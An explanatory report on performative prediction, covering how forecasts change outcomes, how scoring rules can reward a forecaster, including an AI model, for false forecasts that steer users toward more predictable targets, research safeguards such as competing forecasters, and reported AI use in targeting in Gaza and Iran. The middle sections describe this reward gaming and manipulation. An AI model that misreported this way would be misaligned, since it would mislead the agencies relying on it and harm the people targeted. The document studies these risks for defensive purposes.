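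The same reasoning applies when police detain someone because of a forecast. Suppose the forecast gives a man a 30% chance of committing a violent offence this month, and police hold him in a cell for the month. He attacks no one, but detention made that almost certain whether or not he would have attacked someone if free. By Bayes' rule, an official who started with an estimate of 30% should still think there was about a 30% chance that he would have. The month without an attack should not count as a success or a failure for the forecast.

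Releasing people does produce evidence. If a man with a low score goes free and attacks someone, everyone can see the error, but nobody can see the error when police detain a man who would have done nothing. Officials who learn only from visible errors will therefore tend to detain more people.

Evidence about the detained man may still turn up. Police might find a weapon and a written plan, or a court might release him early. Researchers can also compare many similar suspects who came before strict and lenient judges. This comparison can show whether the forecasts were too high for the group, but it seldom shows whether a particular man was dangerous.

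A forecast is harder to check when acting on it destroys the target. Suppose an air force forecasts that fighters will launch rockets from a building next week, and bombs it. No rockets come from the building afterwards, but that would also be true if nobody had planned to launch any. The man in the cell could be released and watched to test the forecast about him, but no similar test is possible for a destroyed building or the people who died in it.

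A strike often also depends on a claim about the present, such as that the building contains weapons. In principle, that claim is easier to check than a forecast, because stored explosives may blow up after the bomb hits or troops may search the rubble. But the strike can destroy the evidence, the attacker may not control the ground, and the lack of a second explosion does not prove that the building held no weapons. If staff log the building as a destroyed weapons store without checking, developers may later train a model on that entry as though it confirmed the forecast.

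The best comparison for the bombed buildings would be buildings with similar scores that nobody bombed. If fighters launched rockets from very few of those, the scores were probably too high. But if an air force bombs every building above a threshold, it has no such comparison for the highest-scoring buildings, where it most needs one.

### Learning a population and steering it

A model can become more accurate by fitting people as they are or by changing them into people it fits better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, the replacement's performative risk is

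PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning reduces Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's error on today's data, while steering reduces the part in brackets, the change in that error once people start to respond to the new model.

In the district with the clashes, the police now forecast 0 clashes a month and see 10. A new forecast of 10 has a squared error of 0 on today's data, but once the police adopt it, clashes rise to 15 and the error becomes 25. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 100 on today's data and 0 once the police adopt it, because clashes then rise to 20. Tests on past data would therefore favour the forecast of 10 and tests after deployment would favour the forecast of 20, but neither test measures whether the district is better off.

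Well-calibrated forecasts can also steer outcomes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however outcomes respond to them. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this result holds even when outcomes change abruptly at a threshold, though the forecaster may have to choose at random between several forecasts. It assumes that forecasts affect people's outcomes but not the characteristics on which the forecasts are based.

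Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event then happens half the time and the average squared error is 0.25, the worst that any forecast could do here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, each with an error of 0.01. Those two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a killing, the second makes it almost certain to happen.

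Steering can also change the order in which a model ranks targets. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) generalises the pattern in the clashes example. The average outcome is s, a part that does not depend on the model, plus b times the prediction. The stable prediction is s/(1 − b), which is 20 when s = 10 and b = 0.5. Plain retraining reaches this value only if b is between −1 and 1. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty for big predictions makes retraining settle even when the model's influence is much stronger. If b is the same for all candidates, the resulting predictions rank them by s, the part that the model did not cause.

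That reassurance fails if officials react more strongly to forecasts about some candidates than about others. Take two districts that would each have 10 clashes a month without forecasts. If b is 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other, the stable predictions are 20 and 50. The police would rank the second district as more dangerous purely because they respond more strongly to forecasts about it.

Hardt also gives a way to measure the forecasts' influence. The forecasts in the original example rose by 10 and then by 5, so b must be 5/10, and the police could calculate the final value of 20 without waiting for it. They would also learn that only 10 clashes a month are unrelated to their forecasts. The method assumes that nothing else changes between rounds, which is unlikely in a real district.

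An agency that changes people's outcomes also finds it harder to learn about everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a German employment office that forecasts who will stay unemployed and sends those people on training courses. The office tries the model in Bavaria before using it nationwide. The more Bavarians it helps, the less its data resemble data on job seekers who have not yet been helped.

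Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the wider population than on the sample, and the limits rise with the share of the sample that changes. They illustrate this with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. If these changes were responses to a model, its loss on the wider population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. The changes account for 0.29 of this, and the limited size of the sample accounts for 0.01. Forecasting 50% for everyone would give a loss of 0.69, so a possible gap of 0.30 is large.

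The limit describes a worst case, in which people in the sample fulfil the forecasts while everyone else defies them, so the true gap may be far smaller. Rodemann and colleagues still draw the practical lesson that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the strongest guarantee, and that the agency can use later data to estimate how many people will react.

### When changing the outcome is the aim

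Prevention programmes forecast harm so that they can prevent it. Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions on outcomes "a feature, not a bug", since people forecast disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. Chicago's visits to likely shooting victims were also meant to prevent the predicted harm. If the visits had worked, fewer of those people would have been shot than the model predicted.

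A forecast that fails to come true does not prove that prevention worked. Suppose a city forecasts 100 shootings, sends out outreach workers and then has 60. The workers may have prevented 40, or the forecast may have been 40 too high. To tell which, the city needs to know what happened to similar people whom the workers did not visit. The evaluation of Chicago's first list used this kind of comparison to try to measure the list's effect.

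Researchers disagree about how far forecasters should embrace their influence on the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions that the philosopher Khosrowi rejects. In the first, forecasters welcome forecasts that change the world for the better, but they may lose the public's trust if they choose figures for their effects. In the second, forecasters try to correct for their influence, which may lose the benefits. An agency can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing what it expects with and without the intervention and leaving officials to argue openly about which outcome they want.

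## When accuracy rewards choosing the more predictable target

An agency that publishes forecasts of what will happen with and without an intervention still needs both forecasts to be honest. The forecaster may be a person, a company or a computer model. If the agency grades the forecaster only on accuracy and then acts on the forecasts, the forecaster can sometimes get a better grade by giving a false forecast that leads the agency to choose an action whose result is easier to predict.

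### Why honest forecasts normally score best

The most common metric for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 50% for everything gives a score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

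If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when p equals q. An honest forecast therefore has the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% or 90% chance.

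Forecasters usually have no control over q(1 − q), but they gain some if their forecasts determine what an agency does. Suppose a police force can search one of two houses for weapons. A search has a 70% chance of finding some in house A and a 10% chance in house B. The force asks for a forecast for each house, searches the one with the higher forecast and grades the forecaster on that house alone.

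If the forecaster reports honestly, the officers go to A and the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If it instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the officers go to B and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. This misreport cuts the forecaster's expected loss by more than half, but it also cuts the chance of finding weapons from 70% to 10%.

Nobody checks the false report about A, because nobody searches A. If this happened every week, officers would find weapons in about 10% of searches, just as forecast, and an auditor who compared forecasts with results would find the forecaster well calibrated.

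The incentive does no harm when the better action is also the more predictable one. If a search of A succeeded 95% of the time, an honest forecaster would have an expected loss of only 0.0475 and no reason to send the police to B. With B at 10%, steering the police from A to B lowers the expected loss only when A's true chance is between 10% and 90%. If A's chance were 5%, the forecaster would lower its expected loss by understating B instead, because a search of A would then be more predictable.

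The same incentive can favour destroying a target. Suppose an air force bombs a building if the forecast puts the chance of rocket fire from it, if left alone, above 70%. The true chance is 50%, and bombing would reduce it to zero. A forecaster who honestly reports 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, because the building stays standing and may or may not be used to fire rockets. A forecaster who reports 90% if the building is left alone and 0% if it is bombed has a loss of zero, because the air force bombs it and no rockets follow. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the extreme case that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

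### Decision markets

Researchers first analysed this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option and an organisation then picks the option with the best forecast. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the options the organisation rejects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses a company's choice between solar and wind energy to show why this fails.

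In the example, the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader honestly corrects the solar figure, the company picks wind and cancels the solar bets, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar figure.

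This payment steers the company towards the option that earlier traders had misjudged, which may not be the most predictable one. Othman and Sandholm proved a more general result in 2010. As Hudson explains, if a user always takes the action that looks best according to a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the user takes the best action.

A rule that rewards some outcomes more than others can work. If the police paid the forecaster a fixed sum whenever a search found weapons, the forecaster would earn the most by recommending A. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment can produce an honest recommendation for any user who wants the highest expected value. But the user must put a value on every outcome in advance. A payment for finding weapons ignores the harm a search does to the people living in the house.

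Asking for a separate forecast for each action does not remove the incentive either. Such forecasts can be correct even when people act on them, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that standard proper scoring rules generally fail to reward the correct ones. One of its proposals is to score only an estimate of the forecaster's own error, (p − q)², and leave out how predictable the event was. The forecaster would then gain nothing by sending the police to B, but the false report about A would still go unpenalized. The police would need results from several equally likely cases to make the estimate, because a single search shows only whether the house held weapons, not how likely that was.

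### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that an organisation can reward honest forecasts for every option if it gives each option some chance of being chosen and divides each score by the chance of choosing that option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have reason to prepare for every question if they know that any of them might be marked, and that those less likely to be marked will count for more if they are.

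Suppose the police search the house with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other house 10% of the time. After this weighting, an honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.30, with 0.21 from A and 0.09 from B. Reporting 5% for A raises the total to 0.72, because the police now search A 10% of the time, and when they do, the large error is multiplied by ten. But even with honest forecasts, searching this way lowers the rate at which the police find weapons from 70% to 64%.

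The police could search the less promising house much less often, but each result would then need much more weight. If they searched it one time in 1,000, each result would have to count a thousandfold, and Hudson points out that training a model this way would take enormous amounts of data. People may also refuse to carry out the random choice. A police chief might agree to search an unpromising house now and then, but bombing a building thought to be harmless just to grade a forecast would be indefensible. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests grading forecasts about rejected options against other experts' forecasts. This avoids the random choice, but it needs other experts whose forecasts are informative.

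### Audits and new scoring rules

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines whether audits would keep a forecaster honest when a single forecast moves the probability of the outcome towards the forecast value. The coin described earlier fits this model. Its correct forecast was 62.5%, but a forecast of 66.7% had a slightly better Brier score.

Suppose an auditor's chance of catching a false forecast equals the squared gap between that forecast and the correct one, 62.5%. If the penalty is one point, the largest possible Brier loss, the best-scoring forecast falls to 64.1% by Chan's formula. A 10-point penalty lowers it to 62.7%. Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, no penalty is large enough to make the correct forecast score best, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

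The audits do work if the forecaster gets a flat fee instead of a score. The forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the penalty, and the correct forecast is the safest way to do that. But the auditor needs to know roughly what the true probability was, and someone who knows that may not need the forecaster. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no events under the Brier score, its error is at most half the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by 0.2 points,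 the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule penalizes the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

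A scoring rule that rewards only honest forecasts may still favour a harmful one. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published, but the scoring rule may give the 90% forecast the highest score.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes grading two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. A forecaster then gains no advantage by shifting the choice to a more predictable action, because that makes the task easier for all the forecasters.

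Suppose two forecasters know the true chances for both houses, and the police use the higher of their two reports for each house. If both report 5% for A and 10% for B, the police search B and the forecasters tie. If one of them switches to an honest 70% for A, the police search A, and the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.21 while the other's is 0.63. If both start out honest, neither can gain by switching to 5% for A, because the police would still use the other's 70% and search A.

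Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the user takes the best action and the forecasts about that action are honest. Forecasts about rejected actions may still be wrong. To make those honest too, the user can sometimes choose at random, but only among actions the user would be willing to take. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve the main result without treating some outcomes as better than others.

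The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A company that knew much more about house B than its rival did would have a reason to want the police to search B, because it could beat the rival by more there. Hudson suggests that the problem is smaller if both forecasts come from one model.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a simulated user's choice. With no safeguard, the models became very accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy about all the other actions rose at first and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving when that decline began. When models competed, both their accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition between two differing forecasts from the same model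 also reversed manipulation the model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the incentive.

### Which training methods revealed the incentive

Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether it could affect a learner without anyone intending it. They distinguished an incentive that exists, because changing the world would improve the score, from one that the training method responds to.

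In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. A model fails if it makes a larger error now in exchange for easier predictions later.

The second test is a game in which the learner is meant to maximize only its reward in the current round. Cooperating lowers that reward by half a point but raises the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that works as intended never cooperates.

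| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one learner | Passed both tests |
| Population-based training | Often failed both tests, especially with many learners |
| A second learning process that adjusts the first | Failed the game when it counted rewards over several rounds |
| Q-learning, one learner | Failed the game in 3 of 5 runs |

Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happen to make their own later tasks easier score better and get copied, even though none of them plans ahead.

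Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed without such competition. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher anyway. It therefore credited its current cooperation with rewards that resulted from cooperation in the previous round.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in simple tests, though in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service that predicted which articles users would click. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests, and the mix of users who stayed, faster than ordinary training did.

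These were toy environments, and the researchers built the news service so that recommendations would change its users. But choosing among models by their results in the field resembles population-based training. If a police force tried ten models, each choosing which houses to search, and kept the one with the best Brier score, it could end up with the model that chose the houses where search results were easiest to predict.

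### Whether ordinary training creates the incentive

The main objection is that developers usually train forecasting models differently, by fitting them to past records in which the outcomes are already fixed. If the records show that searches of houses like A succeeded 70% of the time, reporting 5% only makes the model's score worse. What the police will do with the forecast plays no part in the training.

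Theoretical work by Oesterheld and colleagues supports this objection. They show that repeatedly retraining a model, treating the latest outcomes as given each time, leads under suitable conditions to honest forecasts but does not select the honest forecast that scores best. These forecasts can still cause harm, as with the radiotherapy patients, but not because training rewards the model for steering.

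In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design for advanced AI on the objection. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by pursuing its own goals. The argument relies on such predictors being rare, since each would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. It does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and they have not yet fully specified how to prepare the data.

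Hudson gives four ways in which the incentive could arise even if developers never train a model on the effects of its predictions:

- A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Companies might compete on accuracy, so that customers keep whichever model scored best.
- A model trained on old data might learn to seek good scores in general, and then do so in a setting where it can influence outcomes.
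- Developers might switch to a different kind of training.

The route through competition between companies requires the fewest assumptions about how a model works, and the experiments with population-based training support it. The first and third routes require a model that in some sense aims to score well, and there is little evidence that typical risk-scoring models do.

An honest training method can still leave a mistakenly low forecast for a house uncorrected if nobody searches the house, just as lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. So a low forecast for an unsearched house is not evidence of steering.

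### Language models and deployed systems

Developers now train language models directly on forecasting scores, which makes the objection less reassuring than it was for older risk scores. Some of this training is safe because it uses questions whose answers are already settled, so no forecast can change them. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a model on 2,000 such yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

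*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions that are still open. The model searches for information, gives a probability, and is rewarded according to what later happens. Eight days of this training improved its forecasts on a set of 500 questions. Because the reward comes after the events, a forecast could affect the outcome it is scored on, but only if someone acted on it.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasting agents on the Brier score, proves that the highest reward goes to a model that gathers the best information and reports it accurately. The proof relies on proper scoring, so it would not hold for forecasts that change their own outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that this kind of training can shape the steps a model takes as well as its final answer. In *FutureWorld*, those steps include web searches. An agent that could also send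 emails or place orders would have more ways to make an event predictable.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models trained this way steer outcomes, and there is no known case of this mechanism in a deployed targeting system. The evidence for it is limited to proofs and small simulations. The mechanism also does not apply to some of the best-documented systems. Pasco County's software added up points by a formula, and Allegheny County's developers fitted their models to old records, so neither method rewarded a model for influencing whom officials visited.

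The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no forecasting model has steered its users toward more predictable targets. Such a model would look well calibrated, and armies disclose little about how suppliers train or choose models. The risk would be greatest where an agency acts on a model's highest-ranked targets, grades it only on those targets, and uses the grades to retrain or replace it.

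## Recommended military targets in Gaza and Iran

Armies rarely publish how they choose targets, so most of what the public knows about recommended targets in Gaza and Iran comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The Israeli and American militaries both say that people make the decisions.

### From intelligence to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the American military plans an air strike. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the attacking units.

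Decision-support software can speed up most of these steps. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which also built ELITE for immigration officers. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to sort through drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it now combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in one display, identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes how to do it. An officer can identify a target and choose an attack by clicking on one screen, whereas staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

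*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, from the research groups Airwars and AI Now, uses an invented case to explain how software can do the same for people. An army scores residents from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the enemy, and classifies anyone with at least 7 as a member. A man called Christo scores 7. An analyst has three minutes to check the social media posts, phone calls and camera sightings behind the score, but runs out of time and confirms it. If the army had set the cut-off at 8, the system would not have classified Christo as a member.

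Most reports from Gaza concern people and buildings that software had newly proposed as targets. The best-documented mistake in Iran involved a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years. Software can propose the wrong target because its model is poor or the cut-off score is too low, whereas an old list can be wrong because a site has changed since it was added.

### Lavender and the Gospel

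*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system, also called Lavender, that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

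Lavender's score was an estimate of whether someone already belonged to an armed group, not a forecast of what he would do. The army did not need a forecast because it treated membership as sufficient reason to attack.

According to the officers, the army first checked a sample of the names and found that about 90% were correct. It then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

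If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who belonged to neither group. This figure is uncertain because the army's staff presumably checked the sample against their own intelligence, which could also have been wrong, and because a sample drawn at one cut-off does not show the error rate at a lower one.

The error rate also excludes everyone else in the building. The Conversation describes another reported system, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home, often to their families. Two of the officers said the army usually attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole houses. A strike could therefore hit the intended man and also kill several people Lavender had never marked.

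The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting directorate that used it produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from about 50 a year in Gaza before that. He said the military attacked half of those wartime targets.

Other figures suggest a smaller role for the software. Only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in the 11-day war of 2021 came from the Gospel, or about 18 a day. Kohavi was describing the output of a directorate with hundreds of staff, who may have produced much of it without the Gospel. The directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza by early November 2023, but the military did not disclose how many the Gospel had proposed.

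After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that the Gospel's training data also lacked examples of what wasn't a target, because the military had discarded intelligence on candidates that analysts rejected. Suppose analysts had looked at 1,000 buildings with an antenna on the roof and found that 50 were command posts. A model trained only on those 50 would learn that command posts have antennas, but not that 95% of the buildings with antennas weren't command posts. One of the institute's officials hoped that the military had since fixed this.

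### When commanders want more targets

The officers who spoke to Abraham also said that the cut-off for counting someone as a Hamas operative changed. The total, which peaked at 37,000, rose and fell with it. One officer said that on days when too few people scored high enough, they attacked people with lower scores, while superiors kept demanding more targets.

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the fighting of 2014 and 2021. The number of strikes an air force can carry out, and its leaders want, can determine the cut-off score, just as staffing did in the city that doubled its visits. If 1,000 people on a list score above 90 and the air force attacks 250 a day, officers who must find another 250 on the fifth day have to select people who score in the 80s.

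When officers lower the cut-off for a list, the names they add can be much less reliable than the average error rate suggests. Suppose 19,000 of the first 20,000 names are correct, or 95%. Officers then lower the cut-off until the list has 37,000 names, of which 33,300 are correct, or 90%. Only 14,300 of the 17,000 added names are correct, or 84%. The error rate is about 16% among the added names, more than three times the 5% among the first 20,000.

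Commanders can also create more targets by widening who is eligible. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told The Guardian that the Israeli military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. He believed it was now attacking suspected members' homes regardless of rank. A system that finds ordinary members produces few targets if only senior commanders are eligible, but tens of thousands if all members are. Israeli leaders decided who was eligible, and a more accurate model would not have changed that decision.

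One of the officers defended using Lavender for junior militants. He argued that there is no time in war to investigate each one fully, so it was worth accepting the software's margin of error. Human analysts make mistakes too, and faster analysis can in principle give them more time to look for civilians. But the officer's argument implies that the army would not have investigated and attacked many of these people without the software. For those people, the fair comparison is between a strike based on Lavender and no strike, so a careful analyst's error rate is less relevant.

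### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

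The dispute is partly about what to call the software. A database that combines sources and sorts people by score can function as a target list if officers use it as one. The directives don't prove what officers did, because officers under pressure may skip a check that their orders require.

Under the counterfactual test, how much Lavender selected the targets depends on which account is right. If officers approved nearly every man on the list after a few seconds, a different list would have meant different people being bombed. If analysts independently investigated every name, Lavender would still have influenced whose files they opened, but the analysts would have removed many of its mistakes.

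Six officers gave similar accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that the army used the scores to choose targets. Their accounts are weaker evidence of how often officers changed the cut-off or how many people died because of it. Nobody has published records that match scores with strikes.

Outside specialists have mostly criticised the general approach, because they cannot test the software. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told NPR that such algorithms have high error rates in work that needs precision. Bianca Baggiarini, who teaches at the Australian National University, argued that AI works best when categories are objective and stable. The distinction between combatant and civilian is often neither, and people frequently get it wrong too. Airwars and AI Now warn that risk-profiling models often classify civilians as combatants. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt the reported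 90%, but they do not provide a better estimate.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's total was roughly three times the daily average of about 340.

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that, as planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with the software told the newspaper that combining Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always decide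 what to shoot and when.

Journalists disagree about how much of this Claude did:

- Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag possible targets.
- Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
- Defense One argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly, but helps other parts of Maven work together and makes the system easier to use.
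- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents.

Some of the larger claims seem to confuse targets suggested with targets struck. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, and the Post had reported that the whole system suggested hundreds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 that day. Nobody has published a count of the targets that came from Maven, or of the suggestions that officers rejected.

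For target selection, the ranking matters more than how Claude and the rest of Maven divided the work. The database held thousands of sites, so their order determined which ones American forces would hit first. Maven selected many of the first day's targets if officers mostly kept its order, and fewer if they rearranged the list heavily. This is true even if human analysts had put every site in the database years before.

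Lyngaas reports that retired General Erik Kurilla, who led CENTCOM before Cooper, said the difficulty of gathering and analysing data limited how many targets American forces could find in Afghanistan in the late 2000s. Under Kurilla, CENTCOM built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. There is no report that anyone in the Iran campaign lowered a numerical cut-off, as officers said they did in Gaza. But a force that can strike 1,000 targets a day also needs reliable intelligence on that many targets each day.

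### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had told parents to collect their children because war had broken out, but many parents had not yet arrived.

Counts of the dead differ. Early reports based on Iranian state media gave a total of at least 175, while other Iranian figures gave 168. CNN later cited a state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. In April, a local prosecutor revised the total from 168 to 156, of whom 120 were pupils. Airwars (2026) has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. This last count is probably the most reliable minimum, because Airwars looked for separate sources for the names instead of accepting an official total.

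The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April. The account below comes mainly from officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's building as part of a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a wall separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A play area was visible by 2017. The school also had a website.

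American records did not keep up. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a building is in the database, analysts may not review it again until someone considers striking it.

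In this case, an analyst did notice, and recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but the digital tool the analyst used had no connection to the target database. In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that staff had reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of those senators, wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target."

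### A shortened timetable and missing checks

Before the war, analysts had to update thousands of entries. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, the analysts prioritised moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to American forces. They treated fixed sites as less urgent, so the entry for the base beside the school stayed more than ten years out of date.

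The database warned users that some intelligence was too old. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

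In a related explanation, officials told Bloomberg that the government wanted an overwhelming opening attack and that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before it. The New Indian Express reports that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. The senators pointed out, however, that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

Demand for targets seems to have weakened the standard of evidence in both wars, in Gaza through a lower cut-off score. In the Iran war, commanders needed many targets quickly and approved some that the database had marked as needing another check. They are not reported to have changed any score, but accepting older intelligence resembles lowering a cut-off.

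Staff cuts had removed another check. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of places not to attack (Michigan Public, 2026). CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said that nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. A review might have caught the mistake, since the wall, the playground and the website could all be found. But one person could not have properly reviewed more than 1,000 targets in a few days, and even ten would have struggled.

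Bloomberg's sources also said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven. According to Hindustan Times, they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven helped staff find and rank targets, but some of them seem to have assumed that it also checked the database.

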